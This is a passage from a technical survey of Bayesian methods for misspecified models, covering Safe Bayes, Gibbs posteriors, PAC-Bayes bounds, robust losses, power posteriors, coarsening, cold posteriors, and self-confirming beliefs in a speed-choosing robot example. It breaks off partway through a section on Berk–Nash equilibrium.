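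The last objection is to the word "inconsistency" in the title, which claims more than the regression experiments establish. With 50 or 100 covariates, ordinary Bayes eventually recovers, and existing theorems guarantee this for any finite number. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they have not proved inconsistency for infinitely many. They infer it because recovery takes longer as covariates are added, and because Grünwald and Langford proved it for classification. In practice, though, an analyst with 100 observations and 50 covariates gets bad predictions stated with too much confidence, and adding irrelevant covariates increases the number of observations needed for recovery.

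### Safe for a task

The word "safe" in "Safe Bayes" applies only to particular tasks. Grünwald and van Ommen propose that users of a possibly wrong model state which tasks it is still safe for. In linear regression with normal noise, the tasks are predicting the mean and judging the average squared error of those predictions. The candidate distribution closest to the truth in KL divergence is also best at both, so a method that finds it is safe for them. The method is not necessarily safe for predicting the median, which may differ from the mean. To predict the median, one can run the same algorithm with absolute error in place of the log score.

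Safe Bayes is designed to find the candidate model closest to the truth, even if that model understates a danger. In the load example, it would at best converge on the closest normal distribution, which understates the probability of failure by a factor of 55. In the delivery robot example, the low-risk model understates the danger tenfold, yet ordinary updating favored it by about 10²³ to 1 after 10,000 trips. With η = 0.25, the odds are still typically about 600,000 to 1.

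## Updating beliefs with a loss in place of a likelihood (2006 to the present)

Safe Bayes keeps the likelihood and slows the updating. Another repair replaces the likelihood altogether. Suppose a city wants to know the median response time of its ambulances but has no believable model of the whole distribution of times. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs such a model. A generalized posterior, also called a Gibbs posterior, needs only a loss ℓ(θ, y) that measures how badly a value θ fits an observation y. For the median, the absolute error |θ − y| will do. The update is

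$$\hat\nu(\theta)\propto\pi(\theta)\exp\Big\{-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,y_i)\Big\}$$

where η is the learning rate. With the log loss, −log p(y | θ), and η = 1, the exponential turns back into the likelihood and the formula is Bayes' rule.

### The posterior as the solution to a minimization problem

Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, studied methods that choose a distribution over the candidates by minimizing the expected log loss plus a multiple of the KL divergence from the prior. Zhang's bounds hold for finite samples and do not assume that the truth is in the model. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, which appeared in its final form in 2016, allowed any loss and argued that the result is a valid statement of belief. For a distribution ν over θ, they minimize

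$$L(\nu)=\mathbb E_\nu\Big[\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,y_i)\Big]+\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term favors values that fit the data, and the second penalizes departures from the prior. Let Z be the constant that makes the generalized posterior ν̂ add up to one. Then log ν̂(θ) equals log π(θ) minus the total loss (times η) minus log Z, and substituting this into L gives

$$L(\nu)=\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\hat\nu)-\log Z$$

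Z does not depend on ν, so the minimum is at ν = ν̂. The same algebra gave the worst-case distribution in a KL ball, but that distribution put more weight on high costs, whereas ν̂ puts more weight on low losses.

KL divergence is used as the penalty because of coherence, which requires that an analyst reach the same posterior whether two observations are processed together or one after the other. Bissiri and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of divergences, only KL has this property. Suppose two candidates start at even odds, and the second candidate's loss is 0.5 higher than the first's on each of two observations. With the KL penalty and η = 1, the first candidate's posterior probability is 73% either way. If the penalty is instead half the average squared relative change in the weights, that probability is 75% when the observations are processed together and 74.2% when they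 are processed separately. Coherence determines the form of the update but not which loss to use.

Bissiri and colleagues used the method to group 16 southern US states by their Republican vote in 18 presidential elections. They used no probability model for the votes, and their loss was the squared distance of each vote share from its group's average. The most probable arrangement had three groups of states and three periods, but the posterior showed considerable uncertainty about whether Virginia and North Carolina belonged together. An ordinary clustering algorithm would have returned a single grouping with no measure of uncertainty.

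### Bounds that need no true model

Machine learning researchers reached the same formula by looking for guarantees about future losses, called PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, assumes that the observations are independent draws from some unknown distribution and that the loss lies between 0 and C. No candidate has to be true. An analyst who picks the best of M predictors must allow for having searched, which adds a term in log M to the bound. PAC-Bayes replaces log M with the KL divergence from a prior fixed in advance, so it also works for infinitely many predictors. In a bound due to Olivier Catoni, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution ν satisfies

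$$\mathbb E_\nu[R(\theta)]\le\mathbb E_\nu[r(\theta)]+\frac{\lambda C^2}{8n}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\pi)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda}$$

Here r is the average loss on the data, R is the expected loss on new data, and λ is a constant chosen beforehand. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) notes that the generalized posterior minimizes this bound, and *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) extends such bounds to unbounded losses. Bissiri and colleagues reply that minimizing an upper bound does not by itself justify treating the result as one's beliefs. The bound can also be too loose to be useful when harm is rare. With C = 1, 10,000 trips, a KL divergence of 5, δ = 0.05 and λ = 800, it adds two percentage points to the observed loss, which is 20 times the delivery robot's true injury rate of 1 in 1,000. Other bounds are much tighter when the observed loss is close to zero.

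### Losses that limit the pull of distant points

The log loss is very sensitive to stray readings. A popular alternative comes from the β-divergence, also called the density power divergence:

$$\ell_\beta(\theta,y)=-\frac1\beta\,p(y\mid\theta)^{\beta}+\frac{1}{1+\beta}\int p(z\mid\theta)^{1+\beta}\,dz$$

As β approaches zero, this loss becomes the log loss plus a constant. (Some papers add one to β, so the log loss corresponds to β = 1.) For β above zero, the loss from an observation that is impossible under the model is finite, whereas the log loss would be infinite. The integral ensures that if the model is correct, the true parameter still minimizes the expected loss.

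In a normal model with variance 1 and unknown mean θ, an observation at distance d from θ pulls the estimate toward itself with a force of d under the log loss. Under the β-loss the force is proportional to d·exp(−βd²/2). With β = 0.5, and with both forces scaled to agree at small distances:

| Distance from θ | Pull under log loss | Pull under β-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.32 |
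| 5 | 5 | 0.0097 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.00000000014 |

Suppose 99 readings are spread normally around 0 and someone mistypes the hundredth as 1,000. With a wide prior, the ordinary posterior has a mean of about 10 and a standard deviation of only 0.1, so nearly all its probability is on values far from all the data. The β-loss posterior stays near 0.

If the model is correct, this protection at β = 0.5 requires about 19% more data for the same precision. For a normal distribution in 20 dimensions, it requires about 3.7 times as much data, because almost every observation there is far from the center. Jewson and colleagues warn that a careless choice of β in high dimensions can discard most of the data.

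Two other losses are useful when the analyst cannot compute the model's probabilities. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares real data with simulated data using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are. It is small when real and simulated points are as similar to each other as points within each set are. The kernel Stein discrepancy uses the slope of the log density, which one can often compute even when the density's normalizing constant is unknown. For data from the model, certain expected values involving this slope are zero, and the discrepancy measures how far the corresponding averages in the real data are from zero. A bounded kernel limits one point's influence on the MMD, but the Stein discrepancy needs a kernel that also gives little weight to distant points. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) connects robust posteriors to the older, non-Bayesian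 estimators of Huber and others, which limit the influence of outliers in much the same way.

### Recording errors and disasters

A rare disaster also produces a data point far from the rest. Jewson and colleagues drew 1,000 values, 99% of them from a standard normal distribution and 1% from a normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 5, and fitted a single normal. Under the ordinary posterior, the 1% made the fitted curve wider, and with unlimited data its standard deviation would be 1.22. With β = 0.5, the fitted curve described the other 99% well.

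Whether the robust fit is better depends on what the stray 1% of values are. A value above 5 occurs in this mixture about once in 200 draws. The chance is about 1 in 40,000 under the ordinary fit, and 1 in 3.5 million under a standard normal, which is close to the robust fit. If the stray values are typing errors, 1 in 3.5 million is the right chance for the quantity being measured. If they are real surges in the load on a bridge, that figure is too low by a factor of about 17,000.

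Discounting odd values is right when their cause affects only the record, as when a scale reports pounds as kilograms. *Total robustness in Bayesian Nonlinear Regression* (Chen, Dellaporta and colleagues, 2026) uses the MMD for regressions in which the recorded predictor differs from the true one, as when households report their own spending in a survey. But analysts often cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a reading of 10 came from a loose cable or a real surge, so someone has to check the cable or a second sensor. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) points out that existing robust posteriors protect the parameters without identifying the outliers or estimating how many there are, and proposes a method that does both. This is more useful for safety work because people can investigate the flagged points before deciding to discount them.

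Robust losses can also discount valid data. In the load example, every load comes from the same Laplace distribution. The normal distribution that minimizes the β-divergence with β = 0.5 has a variance of only about 0.62. It understates the failure probability by a factor of roughly 10,000, compared with 55 for the closest normal in KL divergence.

This happens because a normal model ties the probability of extreme loads to the distribution of ordinary ones. A separate model of whether an injury occurs, with a freely adjustable rate, doesn't have this problem. Its best-fitting rate is exactly the observed injury rate under both the log loss and the β-loss. Modeling harm separately therefore removes much of the conflict, at least once some harm has occurred.

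The MMD has a similar weakness. If the kernel's values lie between 0 and 1, adding a disaster of probability 1 in 1,000 to a forecast changes the MMD by at most 0.0014. Random sampling alone typically produces an MMD of about 0.02 for 1,000 draws from a standard normal and a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

### Where the loss and its scale should come from

The posterior can depend heavily on the choice of loss, on β and on η. A loss has no fixed scale, whereas probabilities must add up to one. Switching from meters to centimeters, for example, multiplies a squared-error loss by 10,000. Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to set η, such as matching the expected loss from one observation to the expected loss from the prior. For squared error and a normal prior, this gives 1/(2σ²), which recovers the usual normal model with variance σ². In the election example, two settings of another method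 gave η = 0.0036 and η = 0.0012, which they call quite stable. But tripling η cubes the odds contributed by the data, so 10 to 1 becomes 1,000 to 1.

Jewson and colleagues argue that losses based on divergences need no such adjustment, because a probability model fixes their size. But the size of the β-loss also depends on the units of the data. With β = 0.5, switching from meters to centimeters divides every density by 100 and the loss by 10, which makes the posterior about three times as wide. The log loss only gains a constant, so its posterior doesn't change.

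They reply to the wider criticism that the loss should come from the decision, and that choosing it is a judgment like choosing a prior or a model. They recommend KL divergence when the tails matter, and more robust divergences when the decision has a bounded loss. If a forecast is within total variation distance ε of the truth and utilities range from 0 to 1, the action that looks best under the forecast is at most 2ε worse than the best possible action. In the contamination example, ε is at most about 0.01 for the standard normal, so the expected cost is at most about $2 if the best and worst outcomes differ by $100, and about $20 million if they differ by $1 billion. A bounded loss is therefore not enough to justify ignoring the tails, because the largest possible loss may still be catastrophic.

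Taking the loss from the decision can work well. Suppose the engineer in the load example only needs the probability of a load above 4, and scores each candidate by the squared error of that forecast. The best normal distribution with mean 0 now has variance 1.88, which gives the correct failure probability and which ordinary updating had eliminated. But its expected advantage over the distribution that ordinary updating favored is only about 0.000003 per load. Applying the log loss to the same yes-or-no outcome gives an advantage of about 0.005. With η = 1, squared error therefore needs about 1,800 times as many loads to shift the log-odds equally. The decision can determine what to estimate without determining how fast to learn, which is why tuning methods also aim at the quantity of interest. For instance, Alexopoulos and Demiris (2025) choose the learning rate by the accuracy of the estimated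 causal effect in *On robust Bayesian causal inference*.

### Scoring the average forecast

Changing the loss does not stop a generalized posterior from settling on one candidate as data accumulate. The posteriors in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* stay spread out because they apply the score to the averaged forecast. With the log score, they minimize

$$-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\mathbb E_\nu\big[p(y_i\mid\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\pi)$$

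where the generalized posterior would have the expectation outside the logarithm. Safe Bayes makes the opposite choice because it aims to find one good candidate. If some mixture has a better expected score than every single candidate, then under regularity conditions and with enough data, the new posterior's forecasts are better on average than the generalized posterior's. They are reliably calibrated only if some mixture matches the truth. The method also gives up coherence, since there is no simple rule for adding one observation to an existing posterior.

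McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, made the method easier to compute by approximating the posterior with a limited number of equally weighted parameter values. They applied it to neutrons scattering off calcium nuclei, using a deliberately simplified physical model of a problem with 41 interacting particles. The ordinary posterior's 68% interval covered only half the observations. An MMD loss did not help, because the model's errors were systematic and there were no outliers to discount. The predictively oriented posterior gave more realistic uncertainty, and its range for the softness of the nuclear surface closely matched accepted estimates.

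Comparing the two kinds of posterior can also reveal that a model is wrong. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025), the two posteriors gave nearly identical maps of seismic velocity when the assumed sensor positions were right, and clearly different maps when the positions were wrong.

In the load example, a predictively oriented posterior based on the log score could, with enough data, recover the correct failure probability from normal candidates alone, because a Laplace distribution is an average of normals with different variances. With 500 loads, which typically include one failure or none, the estimate would still depend partly on the prior. An MMD score would again be almost insensitive to a failure rate this low.

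## Raising the likelihood to a power (2015 to the present)

An analyst who distrusts a model can also raise its likelihood to a power η, as Safe Bayes does. The resulting power posterior is popular partly because software written for ordinary posteriors usually needs little change to compute it. A well-chosen η can correct the width of a parameter's posterior. It improves forecasts much less, and with plenty of data it barely changes them.

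### What the exponent changes

Take a normal model with unknown mean θ, a fixed variance σ² and a flat prior. After n observations with average ȳ, the power posterior is

$$\pi(\theta\mid y_{1:n},\eta)=N\!\left(\bar y,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\eta n}\right)$$

Raising the likelihood to the power η divides the posterior variance by η and leaves the center unchanged. In the earlier example, where the model assumed variance 1 and the data had variance 4, the ordinary 95% interval covered the true mean about 67% of the time. Setting η = 1/4 doubles the interval's width and raises its coverage to 95%. For this model, the right exponent is the assumed variance divided by the real variance.

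In large samples, a fixed exponent changes the posterior's spread but barely moves its mean. This holds for any smooth model with a few parameters, whether or not the model is correct. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2023), in *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation*, proved that the mean of the power posterior then behaves like the maximum likelihood estimate. The exponent therefore gives no protection against outliers. With 99 ordinary readings around 0 and one mistyped as 1,000, setting η = 1/4 raises the posterior's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2 but leaves its mean at about 10.

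A single value of η also can't correct several parameters that need different corrections. Suppose an analyst fits a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance to the Laplace loads. The ordinary 95% interval for the mean has the correct coverage, but the one for the variance covers only about 78% of the time. Setting η = 0.4 corrects the interval for the variance but makes the one for the mean far too wide, with 99.8% coverage. The sandwich covariance avoids this problem because it corrects each parameter separately.

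### Conditioning on data that are nearly right

Bayes' rule conditions on the model having produced exactly the observed data, which is false if the model is slightly wrong. In *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* (2015, final version 2019), Miller and Dunson suppose instead that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of idealized data produced by the model. They condition only on the observed data being close to the idealized data, and call the result a coarsened posterior.

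"Close" means that the KL divergence between the two sets of observed frequencies is below some limit R. Since nobody knows R exactly, they give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/a, so the chance that R exceeds a value d is exp(−ad). If x̄ is the observed share of heads in n coin tosses and X̄ the idealized share, the coarsened posterior is

$$\pi(\theta\mid \mathrm{KL}<R)\propto\pi(\theta)\,\mathbb E\big[e^{-a\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar x\,\|\,\bar X)}\mid\theta\big]$$

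A short approximation turns this into a power posterior. For a nearly fair coin, the divergence is about 2(x̄ − X̄)², so the exponential is a bell curve in x̄ − X̄ with variance 1/(4a). The idealized share X̄ itself varies around θ in a bell curve with variance 1/(4n). Averaging over X̄ adds the two variances, which leaves a bell curve in x̄ − θ with variance (1/n + 1/a)/4. The ordinary likelihood has the same shape with variance 1/(4n). Raising a bell curve to the power η divides its variance by η, so the power that turns the ordinary likelihood into the coarsened one is

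$$\eta=\frac{1/n}{1/n+1/a}=\frac{a}{a+n}$$

The argument extends to any finite number of possible outcomes, but Miller and Dunson call it heuristic for continuous data. The n observations now count as ηn = an/(a + n) observations. This number is nearly n when n is much smaller than a, n/2 when n = a, and never more than a.

### Is the coin fair?

In Miller and Dunson's example, experimenters want to know whether a chance of success is exactly one half. They give this hypothesis a prior probability of 50% and otherwise consider every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. Recording errors or slightly different laboratory conditions might shift the share of successes by about 0.02. The expected divergence is then 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008. This should equal 1/a, so a is 1,250.

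If exactly 51% or 56% of the trials succeed, their formulas give these posterior probabilities that the true chance is one half:

| Trials | 51%, ordinary | 51%, coarsened | 56%, ordinary | 56%, coarsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 94% | 1.8% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 96% | practically 0 | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.00005% | 96% | practically 0 | 0.4% |

With 51% successes, the ordinary posterior eventually rejects the hypothesis because of a discrepancy that the experimenters expected from their equipment, while the coarsened posterior does not reject it. With 56% successes, which is well outside the tolerance, both posteriors reject the hypothesis, but the coarsened posterior needs more data.

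A fixed exponent would only have delayed the rejection at 51%. For the earlier coin that lands heads 60% of the time, with candidates at 50% and 80%, the ordinary odds for the fair candidate are about 10³⁷ to 1 if exactly 60% of 1,000 tosses land heads. With η = 0.25 they are 1.5 billion to 1, and after 10,000 tosses they reach 10⁹² to 1. With coarsening and a = 50, they never exceed 68 to 1. A candidate slightly further from the truth therefore keeps some weight however many tosses there are, and the same could be true of a cautious hypothesis.

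Some uncertainty remains however much data is collected, even if the model is exactly right. Miller and Dunson name this as the method's main disadvantage, because the posterior is too spread out when the misspecification is smaller than expected.

### Counting groups and choosing variables

Coarsening is most useful when an ordinary posterior favors ever more complicated explanations as the data grow. Miller and Dunson simulated data from two groups with skewed distributions and fitted mixtures of up to ten normal distributions. They set a = 100 because a sample of that size is enough to reveal the two groups but not their skew. As the sample grew from 20 to 10,000, the ordinary posterior favored more and more components, which together approximated the skewed shapes. The coarsened posterior strongly favored two components at the largest sample sizes. It fitted the overall distribution less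 well but showed the two groups clearly.

This answer was right because the two large groups were the feature of interest. But coarsening can hide a small feature of the data whether or not it is important. A real third group with 1% of the data would appear about once in 100 observations, so a posterior that gives 10,000 observations the weight of 99 could easily miss it.

The choice of a also affected the results in a study of birthweight in 2,379 infants. The ordinary posterior included around 10 of 72 possible predictors. With a = 100, which corresponds to tolerating errors of about 45 grams, the coarsened posterior typically included only body length. With a = 500, or about 20 grams, it added the mother's weight at delivery and, less certainly, the length of the pregnancy. A scientist can judge a tolerance in grams more easily than an exponent, but the judgment still has to come from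 outside the data. Miller and Dunson left open the problem of inferring a from the data.

### Letting the data choose the exponent

Safe Bayes chooses the power η by how well individual parameter values drawn from the posterior predict the next observation. Wu and Martin compared it with three other methods for choosing η, which were designed for different goals.

Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker proposed in 2017 to match information. Their method measures how much a single observation changes the prior, using the squared change in the slope of the log density. It then sets η so that the average change with real data equals the average change that ordinary updating would produce if the model were true. Because the measure is proportional to η², this gives

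$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\text{average change from one observation, if the model were true}}{\text{average change from one real observation}}}$$

In the example with assumed variance 1 and real variance 4, the formula can't reach the ideal value of 1/4. If the prior is centered on the true mean with variance τ², it gives √((1 + τ²)/(4 + τ²)). This is about 0.5 for a very narrow prior and 0.985, almost no correction, for a prior with standard deviation 10.

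Simon Lyddon, Holmes and Walker proposed bootstrap matching in 2019. They refit the model to randomly reweighted versions of the data to measure how much the estimate varies, which in large samples matches the sandwich covariance. They then choose η so that the posterior's total precision matches that of the refitted estimates. With one parameter, η is V/Λ, where V is the curvature of the expected log-likelihood and Λ is the variance of its slope, so the example gives exactly 1/4. With several parameters, η is a compromise between them. For the mean and variance of the Laplace loads, η is 0.8, and the resulting 95% intervals cover the mean 97% of the time and the variance 83% of the time.

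Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin, also in 2019, aimed directly at coverage:

1. Fit the model to the data, and draw many new datasets from the data with replacement.
2. For a trial value of η, compute a 95% credible region from each new dataset.
3. Count how often the region contains the original estimate.
4. Lower η if this happens less than 95% of the time, raise it if it happens more often, and repeat.

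This takes much more computation, and when Wu and Martin wrote their comparison in 2020 there was no formal proof that it works.

### How the methods compare

Wu and Martin first simulated the normal model with the wrong variance. All four methods did well when the error was mild. As the error grew, the coverage of Safe Bayes and information matching fell well below 95%, while the other two methods maintained 95% coverage.

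A harder test used a linear regression with four coefficients and noise that depended on the first predictor. In the most severe version, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 for the top 5% of that predictor's values, 0.1 for the middle 90% and 0.01 for the bottom 5%. The averages over 1,000 datasets were:

| Method | η, n = 100 | Coverage, n = 100 | η, n = 400 | Coverage, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
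| Coverage calibration | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| Safe Bayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Information matching | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Bootstrap matching | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

Bootstrap matching relies on a large-sample formula, and here it made the intervals narrower when they should have been wider. All four methods had the same squared error in their estimates, as expected if η affects only the spread. With heavy-tailed noise that did not depend on the predictors, every method except bootstrap matching had coverage at or very close to 95%.

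Calibration performed best on the measure it was designed to optimize, and Martin helped invent the method, so this result is not evidence that it is best for every purpose. For instance, Safe Bayes is designed to find a good candidate when the posterior is concentrating on bad ones, and these experiments did not test that.

All the methods failed when even the model's best fit gave the wrong answer. Wu and Martin estimated how much a patient's diagnostic measure must improve before the patient is likely to report feeling better. They fitted a logistic curve to data generated from a curve of a different shape. In the most severe case, coverage was about 75% with 100 patients and between 23% and 29% with 400. More data narrowed the intervals around the wrong threshold, and no reasonable exponent could move them.

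Replacing the likelihood with a loss that counts how often a threshold misclassifies patients solved the problem, because that loss is by definition smallest at the true threshold. With 400 patients and the same data-generating curve, calibration chose η = 0.23 and covered the true threshold 96% of the time, while safe Bayes chose 0.97 and covered it 62% of the time. Tuning the exponent therefore helps only once the analyst has chosen a loss that targets the right quantity.

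### Exponents that shrink or explode

Most theory treats the power η as fixed, but a method that tunes it may choose very different values as the sample grows. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) tested this in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, using regressions on up to 5,000 observations. The misspecified model left out a relevant predictor.

Safe Bayes gave a roughly constant η. Choosing η by the cross-validated log score of the averaged forecast gave values that shrank about as fast as 1/n when the model was wrong. This is probably because the missing predictor raised the noise variance to 2, while the model assumed 1, and the forecast can be that wide only if the posterior stays wide. When the model was right, the same method gave an effectively infinite η in about half the datasets, which puts all the posterior weight on the maximum likelihood estimate.

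Ray and colleagues assume standard smoothness conditions and that the chosen η stays close to some fixed sequence as n grows. They prove that if η goes to zero more slowly than 1/n, the power posterior still approaches a normal distribution centered on the maximum likelihood estimate, with covariance V⁻¹/(ηn). They also prove that if η shrinks like 1/n, as in coarsening, the effective sample size stays bounded, so the prior continues to influence the posterior, which may never become approximately normal. They also cover the mixed case, where η sometimes grows without bound and otherwise shrinks.

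The posterior mean needs a stricter condition, that η shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. Suppose the true mean is 1, the model is normal with variance 1, and the prior is standard normal. With 10,000 observations and η = 0.1, the prior pulls the estimate down by about 0.001, a tenth of its standard error. With η = 0.001, the prior pulls it down by about 0.09, or nine standard errors.

These results guarantee where the posterior concentrates, but not its coverage. If η shrinks to zero but ηn keeps growing, the 95% intervals become ever wider relative to the estimate's actual error, and their coverage approaches 100%. Shrinking values of η may also be less common in practice. On subsamples from a survey of 28,155 men's wages, Safe Bayes chose values close to 1, cross-validating the log score always chose an effectively infinite η, and no method chose values that shrank as fast as 1/n.

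### Why forecasts barely change

In the normal example, the exponent that corrects the interval for the mean barely improves the forecast of a new observation. The forecast's variance is 1 + 1/(ηn), where 1 is the variance the model assumes for each observation and 1/(ηn) is the posterior variance of the mean. With 100 observations, the forecast's variance is 1.01 for η = 1 and 1.04 for η = 1/4, but the observations' real variance is 4. A 95% forecast interval covers about 67% of new observations with the ordinary posterior and 68% with the power posterior.

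McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in a paper revised in 2025, proved that this is general. They compare the averaged forecast with the plug-in forecast, which uses only the maximum likelihood estimate and so does not depend on η. Their lemma needs two conditions:

- Near the pseudo-true parameter, small changes in the parameter make only small changes in the forecast, with a constant M limiting how large these can be.
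- The power posterior puts all but an exponentially small part of its weight within a distance of order εₙ from the pseudo-true parameter, and the maximum likelihood estimate approaches that parameter at a rate νₙ, with both εₙ and νₙ going to zero.

The model does not have to be correct. For all η between two fixed positive limits,

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(f_{\hat\theta},\,p_n^{(\eta)}\big)\le 2\max\Big\{\varepsilon_n+e^{-Cn\eta\varepsilon_n^2/M},\ \nu_n\Big\}$$

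with probability at least one minus the right-hand side. Here d_TV is total variation distance, f_θ̂ is the plug-in forecast, p_n^(η) is the forecast averaged over the power posterior, and C is a constant. The right-hand side goes to zero, so every such η eventually gives nearly the same forecast. If the closest candidate is miscalibrated, all these forecasts are miscalibrated too.

The result also explains why cross-validation can produce such erratic exponents. When all values predict almost equally well, small chance variations in the data determine which one looks best.

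Coarsening falls outside the lemma because it prevents the posterior from concentrating. In the normal example, it can produce a forecast with variance close to 4, but only with a = 1/3, which treats the whole dataset as a third of one observation. The forecast is then about right, but the analyst has learned almost nothing about the mean. A better idea, which McLatchie and colleagues credit to Wu and Martin, is to raise each candidate's forecast to the power η as well. With η = 1/4, this turns a normal forecast with variance 1 into one with variance 4.

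The exponent η can matter in small samples. When McLatchie and colleagues estimated the chance of success from 100 yes-or-no trials, the choice of η still affected forecast quality, and in some datasets one value was clearly best. They also warn against simply using the plug-in forecast, which gives zero probability to anything that has not yet happened.

For rare harm, "small" can mean a very large number of observations. Suppose a delivery robot completes 1,000 trips without an injury and the prior is uniform over injury rates. The forecast chance of injury on the next trip is 1/(ηn + 2), which is 0.1% with η = 1 and 1% with η = 0.1. The two forecasts differ by 0.009 in total variation, so they count as close under the lemma, but the second risk is about ten times the first. The extra caution comes entirely from the prior, which has an average injury rate of 50%. Under a prior that favored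 very low rates, a smaller η could make the forecast less cautious.

### Cold posteriors in neural networks

All this suggests that the exponent should be 1 or less when the model is wrong. But Bayesian neural networks, which hold a distribution over the network's weights, often predict better with an exponent above 1. Florian Wenzel and colleagues drew attention to this "cold posterior effect" in 2020. The name comes from physics, where a temperature T corresponds to an exponent of 1/T, so T = 0.1 means an exponent of 10. Many experiments apply the exponent to the prior as well as the likelihood, which sharpens the whole posterior.

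Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, argues that a wrong model produces the effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it gives too much weight to parameters that fit the data poorly. This can happen in the normal model too. Suppose the true mean is 1 and the variance is 1, but the prior puts the mean within about 0.1 of zero. After 100 observations, the ordinary posterior mean is about 0.5. Raising the likelihood to the power 10 moves it to 0.91.

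Underfitting can also come from a likelihood that assumes too much noise. If a normal likelihood assumes a variance of 1 and the real variance is 1/4, the right exponent is 4, because raising the likelihood to that power is the same, apart from a constant, as assuming a variance of 1/4. Zhang generalizes this by showing that a tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different likelihood and prior, so tuning the temperature can amount to choosing a better model. One suggested explanation for the excess assumed noise in image classifiers is that people have filtered and cleaned the datasets, which makes the labels more reliable than the model assumes.

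The effect also appears when an AI system learns by acting. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) trained agents that estimate how much future reward each action will bring. In four simple video games, with 50 runs at each temperature, agents played better with colder posteriors. Colder posteriors also helped on a task that requires exploration, where overconfidence should hurt performance. The usual normal prior fitted the weights of trained networks poorly, and replacing it with a Laplace prior improved performance. Statistical tests also often rejected the assumption of normal errors.

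In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) found that the type of prior made little difference to the cold posterior effect. They tested four priors with seven methods of approximating the posterior on three image datasets, at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The effect was pronounced for methods that treat every weight as independent, and weaker for methods that train several networks and push them to differ from one another. Odgers and colleagues had shown earlier in 2026 that treating weights as independent can make predictions too uncertain, and that lowering the temperature partly corrects this.

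The two results are compatible, because the tasks and approximation methods differ, and Cheng and colleagues tested only simple priors with fixed settings and three runs each. Earlier work had also attributed the effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Cheng and colleagues left it out and still found the effect, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The effect probably has no single cause. The lemma about forecasts does not settle the matter, since its conditions do not hold for these networks, where many settings of the weights can give the same predictions.

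A cold posterior's better average predictions don't justify using it to judge rare dangers. In the delivery robot example, both models are wrong, and the low-risk model understates the danger. After 1,000 trips with one injury, ordinary updating favors the low-risk model by about 200 to 1, and updating with η = 4 favors it by nearly 2 billion to 1.

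## Learning from data that one's own actions produce (2016 to the present)

The results so far assume that the analyst's beliefs do not affect the data. For example, the loads on a structure do not depend on how an engineer models them. But a delivery robot that believes high speed is dangerous will drive slowly and collect data only about driving slowly. The candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence can then depend on the robot's actions, which depend on its beliefs. The robot may settle on a wrong belief that its own behavior keeps confirming, or its beliefs may never converge.

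### A robot that chooses its speed

Suppose a robot will accept up to 10 percentage points of extra failure risk to go fast. It considers only two hypotheses. Under the "flat" hypothesis, it fails on 10% of slow trips and 12% of fast ones, so going fast is worth the risk. Under the "steep" hypothesis, it fails on 2% of slow trips and 30% of fast ones, so going fast is not worth it.

If the true failure rates are 3% at low speed and 13% at high speed, the robot's data will support whichever hypothesis it already favors. A robot that goes fast fails 13% of the time, which is much closer to 12% than to 30%, so it becomes surer of the flat hypothesis and keeps going fast. A robot that goes slowly fails 3% of the time, becomes surer of the steep hypothesis and stays slow. Neither outcome is harmful here, because the true extra risk is exactly the 0.10 that the robot accepts. But if the true rate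 at high speed were 18%, fast trips would still favor the flat hypothesis, and the robot would go on believing that the extra risk was 0.02 when it was 0.15.

Early luck can determine which hypothesis the robot ends up believing. With even odds on the two hypotheses, the robot estimates the extra risk at 0.15 and starts out slowly. If the true failure rate is 3%, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in its first ten trips. A failure makes it speed up, because the flat hypothesis predicts more failures at low speed than the other does.

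If the true failure rates are 9% for slow trips and 28% for fast ones, slow trips support the flat hypothesis, so the robot speeds up, and fast trips support the steep one, so it slows down again. It changes speed whenever its belief in the flat hypothesis crosses 69%. On average, a fast trip moves the log-odds by 0.092 toward the steep hypothesis, and a slow trip moves them by 0.067 toward the flat one. These shifts cancel when 42% of trips are fast, so that is the long-run share. The robot fails on about 17% of its trips, compared with 9% if it always went slowly.

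### Berk–Nash equilibrium

*Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) gave an early example of such endless switching. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) works through a version in which a monopolist can charge $2 or $10. Average sales are 34 at $2 and 2 at $10. The monopolist assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but considers only lines less steep than the true one.

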